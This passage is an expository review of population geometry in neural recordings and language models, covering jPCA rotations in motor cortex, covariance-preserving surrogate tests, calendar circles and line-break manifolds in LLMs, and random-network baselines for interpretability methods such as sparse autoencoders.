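In the second pair, the point goes around twice for each full turn of the stimulus, and in the third pair three times. With narrow tuning, a plot of three components therefore shows a loop with ripples. If the preferred directions were unevenly spaced, the loop would be stretched or dented, but it would still close because 360 degrees is the same direction as zero.

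A ring in population activity adds information beyond single-unit tuning when it appears in conditions that the tuning curves don't cover. Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) recorded cells tuned to head direction in mice. During REM sleep, when the head was still, the population's activity stayed close to the ring it had traced while the mice were awake. Tuning curves measured in a waking mouse don't predict this result, which suggests that connections in the brain keep the activity on the ring.

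### Rotations in motor cortex

Arm movements have no obvious circular variable, so a rotation in motor cortex activity is harder to explain by tuning. Neuroscientists had argued for decades about whether neurons there are tuned to a movement's direction, its speed, or muscle activity. Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, proposed that such tuning is largely incidental. They described motor cortex as a dynamical system, in which the population's current state largely determines its next one, much as a pendulum's position and velocity determine its swing.

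The nine data sets came from four monkeys that reached for targets on a screen, and each set included 27 to 108 types of reach. The analysis method, jPCA, starts with each neuron's average firing rate over time for each type of reach. It scales these rates to similar ranges so that a few very active neurons don't dominate. At each moment, it subtracts the neuron's average across all reaches, leaving only the differences between reaches. PCA then reduces the population to six components, sampled every 10 milliseconds over a 200-millisecond window that begins just before activity changes rapidly.

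The last step compares the state of the population, x, with its rate of change, ẋ. It fits the equation

ẋ = Mx

using only matrices M that are skew-symmetric, meaning that each entry is minus its mirror image across the diagonal. With two components, this leaves

ẋ₁ = −ωx₂ and ẋ₂ = ωx₁,

which describe a point circling the origin at ω radians per second. jPCA then plots the data in the plane where the fitted rotation is fastest.

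Since a skew-symmetric matrix can describe only rotation, jPCA finds a best-fitting plane of rotation in any data. The evidence for real rotation is how well it fits and how much of the activity it covers. In the monkeys, the plane captured 28 per cent of the variance on average, almost as much as the second and third principal components together (29 per cent). The population state rotated the same way for all reaches, even those in opposite directions, and the skew-symmetric matrix fitted nearly as well as an unrestricted one.

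The team ran the same analysis on simulated neurons tuned to velocity, and on others tuned to a mixture of position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. Both simulations matched the neural recordings in number of neurons, firing rates and noise, but neither simulation produced consistent rotations. Recordings from the monkeys' muscles didn't either. Faster reaches did not produce faster rotations, though one might expect them to if the neurons were tracking the hand. The fitted rotation speed was 8.8 radians per second for fast reaches and 9.8 for slow ones in one monkey, and 12.2 and 13.5 in another.

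At those speeds, the state rotates about 100 to 155 degrees in the 200 milliseconds analysed, so the well-known plots show arcs of less than half a turn. Churchland and colleagues report, however, that the whole pattern lasts 1 to 1.5 cycles.

They also showed that adding two rotations, one fast and one slow, could reproduce the activity of a shoulder muscle, with correlations of 0.97 or higher. This makes it plausible that rotations help to drive muscles, but it doesn't show that they do, because the team chose the size and phase of each rotation separately for every type of reach.

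### Rotations from a sequence of responses

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation dynamics*, offered a simpler explanation. They took one of the nine data sets, with 218 neurons and 108 types of reach, and sorted the neurons by when their average firing peaked. Roughly the same order held for individual reaches. A consistent order is enough to produce rotation in the population's activity. If one neuron's firing follows a sine wave and another's follows a cosine, plotting one against the other gives a circle.

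To test this, they simulated 218 neurons whose activity was unrelated to movement. Each neuron fired a single bump of activity slightly later than the neuron before it, with a random height for every reach. At first jPCA showed no rotation. It showed rotation when they delayed the whole sequence by 150 milliseconds in half of the reaches, but not when all the neurons peaked together, even if the timing differed between reaches.

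The real recordings behaved similarly. When Lebedev and colleagues shuffled the reaches separately for each neuron, jPCA no longer found the rotation, but it did after they delayed half of the reaches by 100 milliseconds. They attribute the initial failures to the subtraction of each neuron's average, a step they consider arbitrary. Without it, jPCA produced circles for every version of the data that had a sequence.

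But Churchland and colleagues subtracted the average to exclude trivial explanations such as a sequence that is identical in every reach. After the subtraction, such a sequence could reappear only with delays of 100 to 150 milliseconds, which are large compared with the original 200-millisecond window. Churchland's team had also aligned the trials carefully to the start of the movement. Lebedev and colleagues therefore showed that a sequence with large timing differences is sufficient to produce rotations, but not that the monkeys' data contained differences that large.

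They also used regression to turn the recordings into a figure of eight, and the result held up on reaches left out of the fit. They argue that nobody would call the figure of eight a mechanism, so a circle shouldn't be treated as one either. This comparison is less fair than it looks, because regression on 218 neurons can build a curve from patterns that account for very little of the activity, while jPCA can use only the six largest components.

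Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), who defend the dynamical view, had already looked at timing in *Neural population dynamics during reaching are better explained by a dynamical system*. They found that velocity-tuned neurons produce rotations if they respond at different delays. They also swapped data between reaches, separately for each neuron, while keeping the overall relationships between neurons. The rotations in the monkey data and in a dynamical model depended on the original pairing of neurons and reaches, but those in the velocity-tuned model did not. Lebedev and colleagues reply that some of these swaps may have stopped jPCA from working, as happened in their own shuffles.

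Seely, Kaufman and colleagues (2016) tested for dynamics without jPCA in *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles of Areas M1 and V1*. If neurons follow a few outside signals, such as the velocity of the hand, each neuron's response is a mixture of those signals, so the data should be simplest when compared across neurons. If a dynamical system produces the activity, a few numbers describing its starting state should determine the rest of the activity in a given reach, so the data should be simplest across conditions. All the data sets from visual cortex were simplest across neurons, and all those from motor cortex were simplest across conditions. Only the dynamical models, among existing models of motor cortex, matched the motor cortex result.

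This is good evidence against the arbitrary simulation, in which every neuron had an independent random height for every reach, so no small set of numbers can summarise a reach once the average is removed. It is weaker evidence against sequences in general, because a real sequence might vary between reaches in only a few ways.

### Surrogates that keep the covariances

In *Structure in neural population recordings*, Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) developed a general test for claims like these. They arrange a recording as a three-dimensional array of units, times and conditions, then calculate the covariances between units, between times and between conditions. Next, they generate surrogate data that keep the averages and these three sets of covariances but are otherwise as random as possible (samples from the maximum-entropy distribution).

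Each of the three covariance matrices has its own eigenvectors, as in PCA. Multiplying a pattern across units by a pattern across times and a pattern across conditions gives one building block, and a surrogate is the sum of all such blocks in random amounts. Each amount comes from a normal distribution with variance

1/(αᵢ + βⱼ + γₖ),

where i, j and k identify the three patterns. A computer adjusts the α's, β's and γ's until the surrogates have the same covariances as the recording on average. The researcher then puts many surrogates through the original analysis. If they show the pattern as strongly as the recording does, the pattern is an expected result of the averages and covariances.

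Elsayed and Cunningham applied the test to two published claims. One concerned prefrontal cortex in monkeys that compared two vibrations, as in the task that Kobak and colleagues analysed. Single neurons there respond to mixtures of the stimulus and the decision, but researchers had found weighted sums of the neurons' activity that separated stimulus from decision. The surrogate data allowed much the same separation. The weighted sums could still be useful to the brain, but finding them added little to what the covariances already implied.

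The other claim was that activity in motor cortex has dynamical structure. An equation in which the current state determines the next fitted the recordings better than it fitted surrogate data with the same covariances, so smoothness and correlated firing don't explain the rotations.

The motor result doesn't settle the argument about sequences. In the maximum-entropy surrogates, the covariance between unit A now and unit B a moment later is the same, on average, as that between unit B now and unit A a moment later, so no unit consistently leads another. Rotations and sequences both need some units to lead others. Recordings can therefore show stronger rotation than the surrogates whenever units respond in a consistent order that varies in strength between conditions, whatever produces that order.

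Later work has suggested more possible causes of the rotations. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* found them in both motor and somatosensory cortex when a device pushed on a monkey's arm and the monkey had to correct its posture. Somatosensory cortex processes signals from the body, so rotations need not come from a pattern generator inside motor cortex. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* attributes rotations to activity that spreads across the tissue, reaching some neurons before others. It also lists studies that have applied jPCA to visual, prefrontal and auditory cortex, and to people, mice and rats. One of these, *Neural population dynamics in human motor cortex during movements*, tested two people with the motor disease ALS as they moved a cursor with a finger.

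Rotations are weak or absent in motor cortex when monkeys grasp objects instead of reaching for them. The motor rotations thus seem to reflect real structure in the timing of activity across neurons, which velocity tuning without delays does not predict. Another jPCA plot won't show whether motor cortex generates that timing itself. Humphries makes a related point about dimension reduction in general, that seemingly harmless choices can make a population pattern look either fundamental to how the brain works or like a mere summary of its neurons.

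### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for features that need more than one direction. They found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

Chance is a poor explanation for these circles. Seven points can appear in 720 orders around a centre, and only two of them, clockwise and anticlockwise, follow the order of the week. A random arrangement would therefore have the right order 1 time in 360, or about 1 time in 36 if a researcher tried all ten planes formed by the top five components. For the twelve months, the probability in a single plane is about 1 in 20 million.

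But the order could come from the text rather than from anything the model does with it. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the circles from how often words appear near each other. Their theory concerns simple models that learn one embedding per word. These models approximately learn the largest components of a matrix with entries

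log[Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ)],

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur close together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. If the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the matrix has the same structure as the covariances in the ring example, so the embeddings are again pairs of sine and cosine waves, and the first pair is a circle.

The theory predicts an open, rippled curve for years of history, which have a beginning and an end. For places, it predicts slow waves across a map. All these shapes appear in embeddings trained on Wikipedia, and similar ones appear in large language models. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and derives a spherical arrangement that researchers had found for objects in the night sky.

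Karkada and colleagues also deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the Wikipedia statistics. The embeddings still placed the months in a circle, in the right order. (They left out "May", which has other meanings.) Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, and a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the circle, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The circle therefore reflects a seasonal pattern in much of the vocabulary, not just months appearing together.

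The circle is still a real description of the activations, but we should expect one in a model that has learned which words go together, even if the model can't calculate which month comes five months after November. The theory has limits in larger models, which also use context. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer.

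### Does the model use the circle?

A model could use a circle for calendar arithmetic, adding three days by rotating three-sevenths of a full turn. Engels and colleagues reported that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles this way. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at a related model, Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it adds ordinary numbers. Asked for the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 to February.

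They located the addition by patching, that is, copying part of the activations from one prompt into another. The two inputs combine at layer 18, at the last token of the question. If the model added by rotating a circle, one would expect to find a circle for the answer there, but they couldn't reliably find one until layers 22 to 25. When they copied the result of "6 + 8" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied in the other direction, it answered with the plain sum or the sum plus 100 in over 60 per cent of cases, and never with a month.

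The model answered some questions with the wrong month, such as which month is 20 months after October. Even in these cases, patching its result into an addition problem produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of interventions. The model had often done the addition correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

The model uses circles for the addition, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers instead of every 7 or 12. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for these circles on plain addition, then used the probes to steer the model's answers about days, months and hours. Steering is better evidence than a plot that the model uses the circles, although the researchers had to amplify the circles tenfold to get the effect.

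The two sets of findings may be compatible. Llama-3.1-8B still represents weekdays in a circle at the word for the day, and an intervention there could change which day the model reads. The answer would then change regardless of whether the model computes it by rotating around a circle or by adding numbers.

Papers disagree on whether the space between the points means anything. Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted a smooth curve through the seven days and found that pushing activations along it at a late layer changed the output smoothly. Engels and colleagues had also reported that the circles reflect continuous time, with early hours shifting a day towards the one before it. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the weekdays are seven separate states that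 happen to lie in a circle.

Steering around the circle at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B barely changed the output near each day but changed it quickly in between. In sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}", varying the clock time shifted the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding "very rainy" produced shifts of a similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day hardly affected the hour the model predicted, but an equally large push in the direction that separated late from early hours changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

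In nearly 50,000 excerpts of ordinary web text, the activations also clustered around the seven days, with almost none in between. The steps may be partly due to the days having seven separate words. When the team removed those words from the possible outputs, the steps shrank but did not vanish.

This result may not apply to every curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines a continuous quantity, the average of a distribution of numbers that the model is predicting. Steering along the fitted curve kept the predictions closer to the intended distribution than steering in a straight line did. Weekdays give only seven averages, so a smooth curve drawn through them is mostly the researcher's interpolation.

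### A curve that counts characters

The clearest language-model parallel to place cells involves line breaks. In text with a fixed line width, a model has to determine when the next word won't fit, although it receives only tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this and found ten sparse features that each respond to a range of positions in the line, with wider ranges further along. Two were active at around 35 to 55 and 45 to 65 characters, respectively.

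Averaging the activations for each count from 1 to 150 produced a twisting curve, and six principal components contain 95 per cent of the variance in these averages. A linear probe can also predict the count well (R² = 0.985), so a researcher who used only the probe might have concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line.

The twists add little information beyond the tuning. Gurnee and colleagues show this with a made-up circle of 150 points, each similar to its neighbours and unrelated to the rest. Squeezing the points into five dimensions produces the same kind of ripples, for the same reason that narrow tuning curves do in the ring example. The same mathematics produces the phantom oscillations that Shinn described. Gurnee and colleagues see the ripples as an efficient way to keep many counts distinguishable in a few dimensions. That may be why the model learns such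 a curve, but we can't confirm this from the shape.

Covariance-preserving surrogates would lead to the same conclusion. If a researcher arranged the activations by unit, count and passage, the surrogates would keep the covariances between counts, which largely determine the shape of the curve. Nearly every surrogate would therefore have a similar curve, so the test couldn't show that the shape is special.

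The way the model combines this curve with the curve for line width goes beyond single-unit tuning. In the model's activations, the two curves are only loosely aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 between matching points. One attention head, a component that compares information across tokens, rotates them so that they line up almost perfectly, with each count matched to a slightly larger width. The head therefore responds strongly when the line is nearly full. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no alignment.

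Gurnee and colleagues also removed the curve's six dimensions and, for comparison, random sets of dimensions. Removing the curve's dimensions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt that ended 42 characters into a line, the researchers replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for other counts, and this changed whether the model broke the line or wrote "aluminum".

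## Comparing a trained network with an untrained one

Surrogate data replace the recordings, but researchers studying an artificial network can replace the network instead. They keep its architecture, draw its weights at random, and run the same analysis on the same inputs. If tuned units or readable features appear in this untrained network, training can't have produced them.

Findings reported in trained networks often turn up in untrained ones too. Untrained image networks contain units that pass tests for place cells, and SAEs trained on untrained language models yield latents that are easy to describe. This usually means that a particular test can't be used to separate what a network has learned from what was already in its input, not that the findings in trained networks are illusions.

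### Why random weights produce tuning

Suppose a camera moves around a room, and x(s) is the list of pixel values it records at location s. An untrained unit computes a weighted sum w·x(s), with each weight drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For two locations s and t, the unit's responses differ by

w·x(s) − w·x(t) = w·(x(s) − x(t)).

Across random draws of the weights, the difference between an untrained unit's responses to two images has a standard deviation equal to the distance between the images. The unit therefore gives nearly the same response at locations with nearly the same view, and its response changes smoothly as the camera moves.

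With N such units, the squared distance between the responses to two images, divided by N, estimates the squared distance between the images themselves. The typical relative error is √(2/N), or about 2 per cent for 4,096 units. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma extends this to a collection of images. The number of units needed to keep all the distances roughly right grows only with the logarithm of the number of images and doesn't depend on their number of pixels.

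Most networks then set negative responses to zero, a step called a ReLU. When a layer has many units, two inputs separated by an angle θ come out separated by an angle whose cosine is approximately

[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/π.

By the formula for a single untrained layer, an angle of 10 degrees between two inputs becomes 9.8 degrees, 30 becomes 28, and 90 becomes 71. The tutorial *Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma, Linear and Nonlinear Random Projections, Random Fourier Features* (2021) sets out the theorems behind this kind of preservation. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015) applies the idea to deep networks and argues that they separate data by the angles between points, even without training. It also says that distances shrink most when the angle is small, whereas the single-layer formula shrinks them most when the angle is large, but in both cases nearby inputs stay close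 together.

A smooth response becomes a place field when a threshold removes everything but its peaks. Over random draws of the weights, w·x(s) is a Gaussian process across the floor, which Mainali and colleagues also used to model hippocampal place fields. Suppose the similarity between views falls off with distance as a Gaussian whose standard deviation is a fifth of the floor's width. A unit that is active only where its response is more than 1.5 standard deviations above average will be active on about 7 per cent of the floor, typically in one or two patches, and many laboratories would call a rat neuron with this pattern a place cell.

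The view also depends on which way the camera points, so a random unit will usually respond more strongly to some directions as well. Because the unit's weights apply to the whole image, the same unit should tend to be tuned to both place and direction.

### Place cells in object-recognition networks

In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) looked for such units in networks designed to recognise objects. They built a virtual laboratory and moved a simulated animal around a square patch of its floor, on a grid of 289 locations. At each location they took 24 pictures, 15 degrees apart, for a total of 6,936. They passed the pictures through trained and untrained versions of three networks (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer). The networks processed one picture at a time and received no information about movement.

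The team then classified the units by criteria from neuroscience. A place unit had to have a field covering at least 10 pixels of the activity map and at most half its area. If each location is one pixel, that range is 3.5 to 50 per cent of the floor, which many smooth random maps would satisfy. Head-direction units had to prefer some directions over others, and border units had to be more active near a wall than in the centre. Many units in the trained VGG-16 passed, most of them on more than one criterion, and the untrained networks also contained units that passed.

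Luo and colleagues also trained linear decoders to predict the animal's location, direction and distance from the nearest wall. The decoders did better than chance for every network, trained or not, even when they learned from only 30 per cent of the locations and were tested on the rest. They did somewhat worse with the untrained VGG-16 than with the trained one. This was a fairly easy test of generalisation because, if 30 per cent of the grid is chosen at random, about 94 per cent of the remaining locations away from the edges have at least one training location right next to them. The decoder therefore mostly has to interpolate between similar views.

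To find out whether the decoders depended on the spatial units, the team ranked the units by how spatial they were, removed the top ones and trained new decoders on the rest. They ranked place units by number of fields and by the strongest activity within a field, and used separate rankings for direction and border tuning. Removing even a large proportion of the top-ranked units hardly changed accuracy, and removing the same number of units at random had a similar effect. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original decoder reduced accuracy more, but some decoding was still possible.

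Luo and colleagues concluded that spatial cell types are inevitable in complex systems and unnecessary for spatial cognition. They recommended that neuroscientists stop cataloguing cell types that match their intuitions.

The removal result supports "superfluous" only in a limited sense. Suppose the activations of 4,096 units vary in only 100 independent ways. Almost any 100 of the units would contain everything a linear decoder could use, so removing any 90 per cent of the units would do very little harm to a retrained decoder. The experiment shows that information about location is spread widely through these networks, but it can't show which units a system relies on, because the system here is a decoder that the researchers refitted after every removal. The ranking is also questionable, because a unit with many scattered fields ranks high on number of fields, while a classic place cell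 in a small box has one.

### The reviewers and the reply

The journal eLife published *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* in August 2024 with three public reviews. Its editors called the findings "important" but the evidence for the conclusion "incomplete".

One reviewer was largely convinced but asked why the study left out grid cells, and wondered whether critics of cell types had already won the argument it was making. The other two objected that the model units did not behave much like the brain's. Most of the tuned units in the network were also tuned to direction, as expected of units that respond to particular views, and only a small minority were tuned to place alone, whereas many place cells in the hippocampus have little directional tuning. Real head-direction cells fire almost independently of the animal's location, and when an experimenter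 rotates a landmark, their preferred directions all rotate together, including those facing away from the landmark. Place cells and head-direction cells also keep working in the dark, when an image network would have nothing to process.

The reviewers also pointed out that the study never measured whether the brain's tuning is stronger or more reliable than the network's. One wrote that showing a null hypothesis exists is not enough, and that someone has to test whether the experimental data do better than it. The same reviewer complained that the study ignored causal evidence, including experiments in which stimulating place cells changed an animal's behaviour.

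Luo and colleagues replied that they were offering a null model, not a model of the brain. They argued that if a network with no spatial purpose passes the tests for spatial cells, anyone claiming a special role for those cells has to rule out the simpler explanation. They planned new experiments with different rooms and with blurred images, since rats see less sharply than these networks. In December 2025, eLife still marked the paper "Not revised".

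The null model does show that finding some units that pass a place-cell criterion isn't enough to conclude that a system is specialised for navigation. But most of what neuroscientists know about place cells goes beyond this criterion, and Luo and colleagues didn't compare their networks with any of it. Their claim about the brain therefore rests largely on the resemblance of a few example maps.

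Other researchers have compared random models with the brain more directly. The model of Mainali and colleagues reproduced the sizes and spacing of real place fields. Based on this result, *Hidden order in the brain’s GPS*, an account from Azeredo da Silveira's institute, IOB, suggests that the fields may arise from mostly random connections between neurons. *Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay* simulated networks with randomly assigned clusters of neurons and no learning about the environment, and compared their place fields with those of rats running on an unfamiliar W-shaped track. The distributions of peak rate, field size and spatial information were similar in shape but didn't match exactly.

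Evidence from real rats also suggests that visual similarity matters. Tanni, de Cothi and Barry (2022), in *State transitions in the statistically stable place cell population*, recorded place cells in large enclosures and built a virtual copy of the largest one. The population's activity changed with position at the same rate as the visual scene. Fields were small and numerous near the walls, where a short step changes the view a lot, and larger and more spread out in the middle. Luo and colleagues took their limits on field size from this study, which supports their idea better than their own criterion does because it tests a quantitative prediction. Visual similarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because place cells keep firing in the dark.

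### Faces and numbers without training

Random networks can also make a biological finding more plausible. Infants and monkeys with no training in numbers have some sense of quantity, so researchers need to explain how neurons could be tuned to number before an animal learns about it. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes work that found number-selective units in randomly initialised networks, which suggests that random wiring could be enough to get such tuning started.

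*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports similar results for faces. Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the fifth layer responded significantly more to faces than to other images (p < 0.001), compared with about 22 expected by chance. Such units made up 0.58 per cent of the fifth layer but only 0.008 per cent of the first, so repeated random filtering seems to make them more common.

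A random unit can respond this way without anything like a concept of a face. If face images differ from the other images in their arrangement of light and dark patches, some random filters will respond to that difference. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* reduced the risk of trivial differences by matching its images for brightness, contrast, size and position, and still found units selective for particular objects. Shape had to remain as a cue because people recognise objects such as chairs by their shape.

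### Readable latents in an untrained language model

A fair comparison is easier in language models, because the trained and untrained versions can go through the same procedure. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained a separate SAE on each layer they studied, using 100 million tokens of text and allowing 32 active latents per token.

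They did this for the trained models and for three kinds of random model. The first was Pythia before training. For the second, they redrew every weight at random but kept the average and spread of each weight matrix. The third was the same except that it kept the trained token embeddings. As a control, they also ran the trained model on noise, giving each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

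The team picked 100 latents at random from each SAE. A language model described each latent from examples of text that activated it, then judged whether the tokens marked in a set of passages fitted the description. The score was the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing. In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped at most layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. Measures of how well the SAE rebuilt the activations were also often similar.

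The result depends on model size. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. This fits a 2023 finding by Trenton Bricken and colleagues that such scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one. SAE size may be part of the reason. The SAE for the 6.9-billion-parameter model has 262,144 latents, about five for every token in the model's vocabulary, so it can easily give each common token its own latent. The SAE for the smallest model has 32,768, fewer than one per token.

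A latent that is active only on the word "Canada" is easy to describe and recognise, and random layers preserve enough information about each token for an SAE to find such latents. To check for this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over tokens. If a share pᵢ of a latent's total activity falls on token i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ bits. It is 0 for a latent that responds to one token and 3 for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, but in the random models it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way.

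So the latents differed even where their scores did not. An average score can easily hide this. Suppose every latent in a random model responds to a single word and scores 0.90. In the trained model, half the latents respond to single words and score 0.95, while the other half respond to something more abstract, such as sarcasm, and score 0.85 because sarcasm is harder for a judge to spot. Both models average 0.90. (High entropy isn't proof of abstraction either, since the latents from the noise control had the highest entropy of all.)

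Heap and colleagues suggest that text itself has the structure an SAE looks for. If an input x is a sum of a few features out of many, it can be written as x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and most entries of z are zero. After a layer with random weights W, it becomes

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active. In simulations, a small random network also made data look sparser than the input, so some of the structure may come from the architecture. The team does not settle which explanation matters more.

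According to a comment on the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other SAE researchers accepted the result as valid but thought the automated method of describing latents partly explained it. The commenter was not surprised that an SAE would learn features of the data instead of features of the model. This distinction is probably the most useful way to describe the problem, because a latent for "Canada" correctly indicates that the text mentions Canada but shows almost nothing about what the model does with that information.

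By contrast, Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers that played chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that useful ideas in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or line up with single tokens. These ideas are therefore less likely to appear in a random network.

### Random directions in a trained model

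A researcher can also keep the model unchanged and randomise the directions used to analyse its activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this with BERT and found that, for random directions, the sentences that activated them most were as easy to interpret as those for real neurons. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea within the SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

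An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the direction each latent adds to the reconstruction. The team tested three restricted versions. One froze the decoder's directions at random values, and another froze the encoder's. The third, called "soft-frozen", let the decoder's directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. They compared these with ordinary SAEs on activations from the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

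Restricted and fully trained SAEs had very similar main scores. For interpretability, restricted SAEs scored 0.87 and fully trained ones 0.90, where guessing would give 0.5. On sparse probing, which measures how well a single latent identifies a concept such as positive sentiment, they scored 0.69 and 0.72. On causal editing, they scored 0.73 and 0.72. This test checks whether changing some latents can, for example, make a model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the city's language.

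Most of the near-ties involve the soft-frozen version, which is much less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to another direction that training favours. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.6 allows for a lot of learning. Training could also change the encoder freely.

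The fully frozen versions did worse on several measures. In one comparison, an ordinary SAE explained 85 per cent of the variance in the activations, the soft-frozen version 79 per cent, and versions with a fully frozen decoder or encoder 58 or 60 per cent. On causal editing, ordinary SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74, those with frozen decoders 0.57 to 0.62, and those with frozen encoders 0.63. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

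Sparse probing separated the partly frozen SAEs from the ordinary ones least. In one setting, the SAE with the frozen decoder and the ordinary SAE both scored 0.70, and the one with the frozen encoder scored 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match any given concept by chance. Unlike a lucky correlation in a small sample, such a match will hold on new text, because a random direction that points partly towards "positive sentiment" carries real information about sentiment.

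To test the SAEs against known answers, the team built artificial activations by summing random selections from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and others extremely rare, as seems to be true of real models. All four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, nearly all among the most common.

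The distribution of feature frequencies helps explain this gap. The frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 3 in a million samples to 6 in a hundred, so the most common 9 per cent of features account for roughly 59 per cent of all feature activations. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance while missing nearly every feature, and a good reconstruction doesn't show that it has found a rare one, such as a representation of deception.

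The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When all the features were equally common, it recovered 99.9 per cent, while another type, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about two-thirds of the variance. The failure therefore depends on the type of SAE and the data. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs in general.

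### Sentiment in a random BERT

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare results like these to the dead salmon that seemed to respond to photographs. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not been trained on.

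The analogy is somewhat misleading. The salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, so the standard corrections for multiple tests removed the effect. The random BERT did contain information about the reviews. It gives each word its own random vector, so the average over a sentence is roughly a random projection of the words in it. Negative reviews use words like "awful" more often, so their averages tend to differ from those of positive reviews. No correction should remove this signal, because it is real, but it would be a mistake to conclude that BERT learned it.

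Méloux and colleagues propose a formal test. The researcher runs the same analysis on B networks with different random weights and counts how many score at least as well as the trained network. If k of them do, then

p = (1 + k)/(1 + B).

The comparison used 20 random networks, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or 0.048. If one random network matches the trained one, p rises to 0.095. A researcher who tests 12 layers and applies a Bonferroni correction would need at least 239 random networks for any layer to pass at the 5 per cent level.

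In a larger version of the sentiment experiment, with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing. None did significantly better than probes on the random networks, although the later layers came closer. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. Because there were so few random networks, layers without a significant advantage may still have learned something about sentiment, and the improvement in later layers suggests that some did.

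The third experiment tested whether a small Pythia model represents where places are. The team kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone predicted latitude and longitude far better than guessing. By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random versions, which is good evidence that those layers add something. With 20 random networks, the p-value is 0.048 whether the trained model beats them all narrowly or by 25 standard deviations, so the size of the difference is worth reporting too.

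### What to randomise, and what a tie means

These studies randomise different things, and each baseline answers a different question.

| What the researcher randomises | What remains | What a higher score for the real model suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The input vector of every token, each time it occurs | The trained weights | The result depends on what the text says |
| All the weights | The text and the architecture | Training added something |
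| All the weights except the embeddings | What the model learned about single tokens | The later layers added something |
| The directions used to analyse a trained model | All the trained activations | The chosen directions are better than arbitrary ones |

The scale of the random weights also affects the comparison. Heap and colleagues found that Pythia models with randomly redrawn weights resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained model did, probably because redrawing preserved the scale of the trained weights. A researcher who compared the trained model only with its starting weights could mistake a difference in scale for a difference in what the model represents.

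When a trained and an untrained network get the same score, the score is usually the first thing to doubt. The trained Pythia can continue a paragraph sensibly and the untrained one can't, so they must compute different things. A score that is the same for both doesn't capture that difference, so a high score is poor evidence that a latent reflects something learned. But matching scores don't show that any particular latent in the trained model is spurious.

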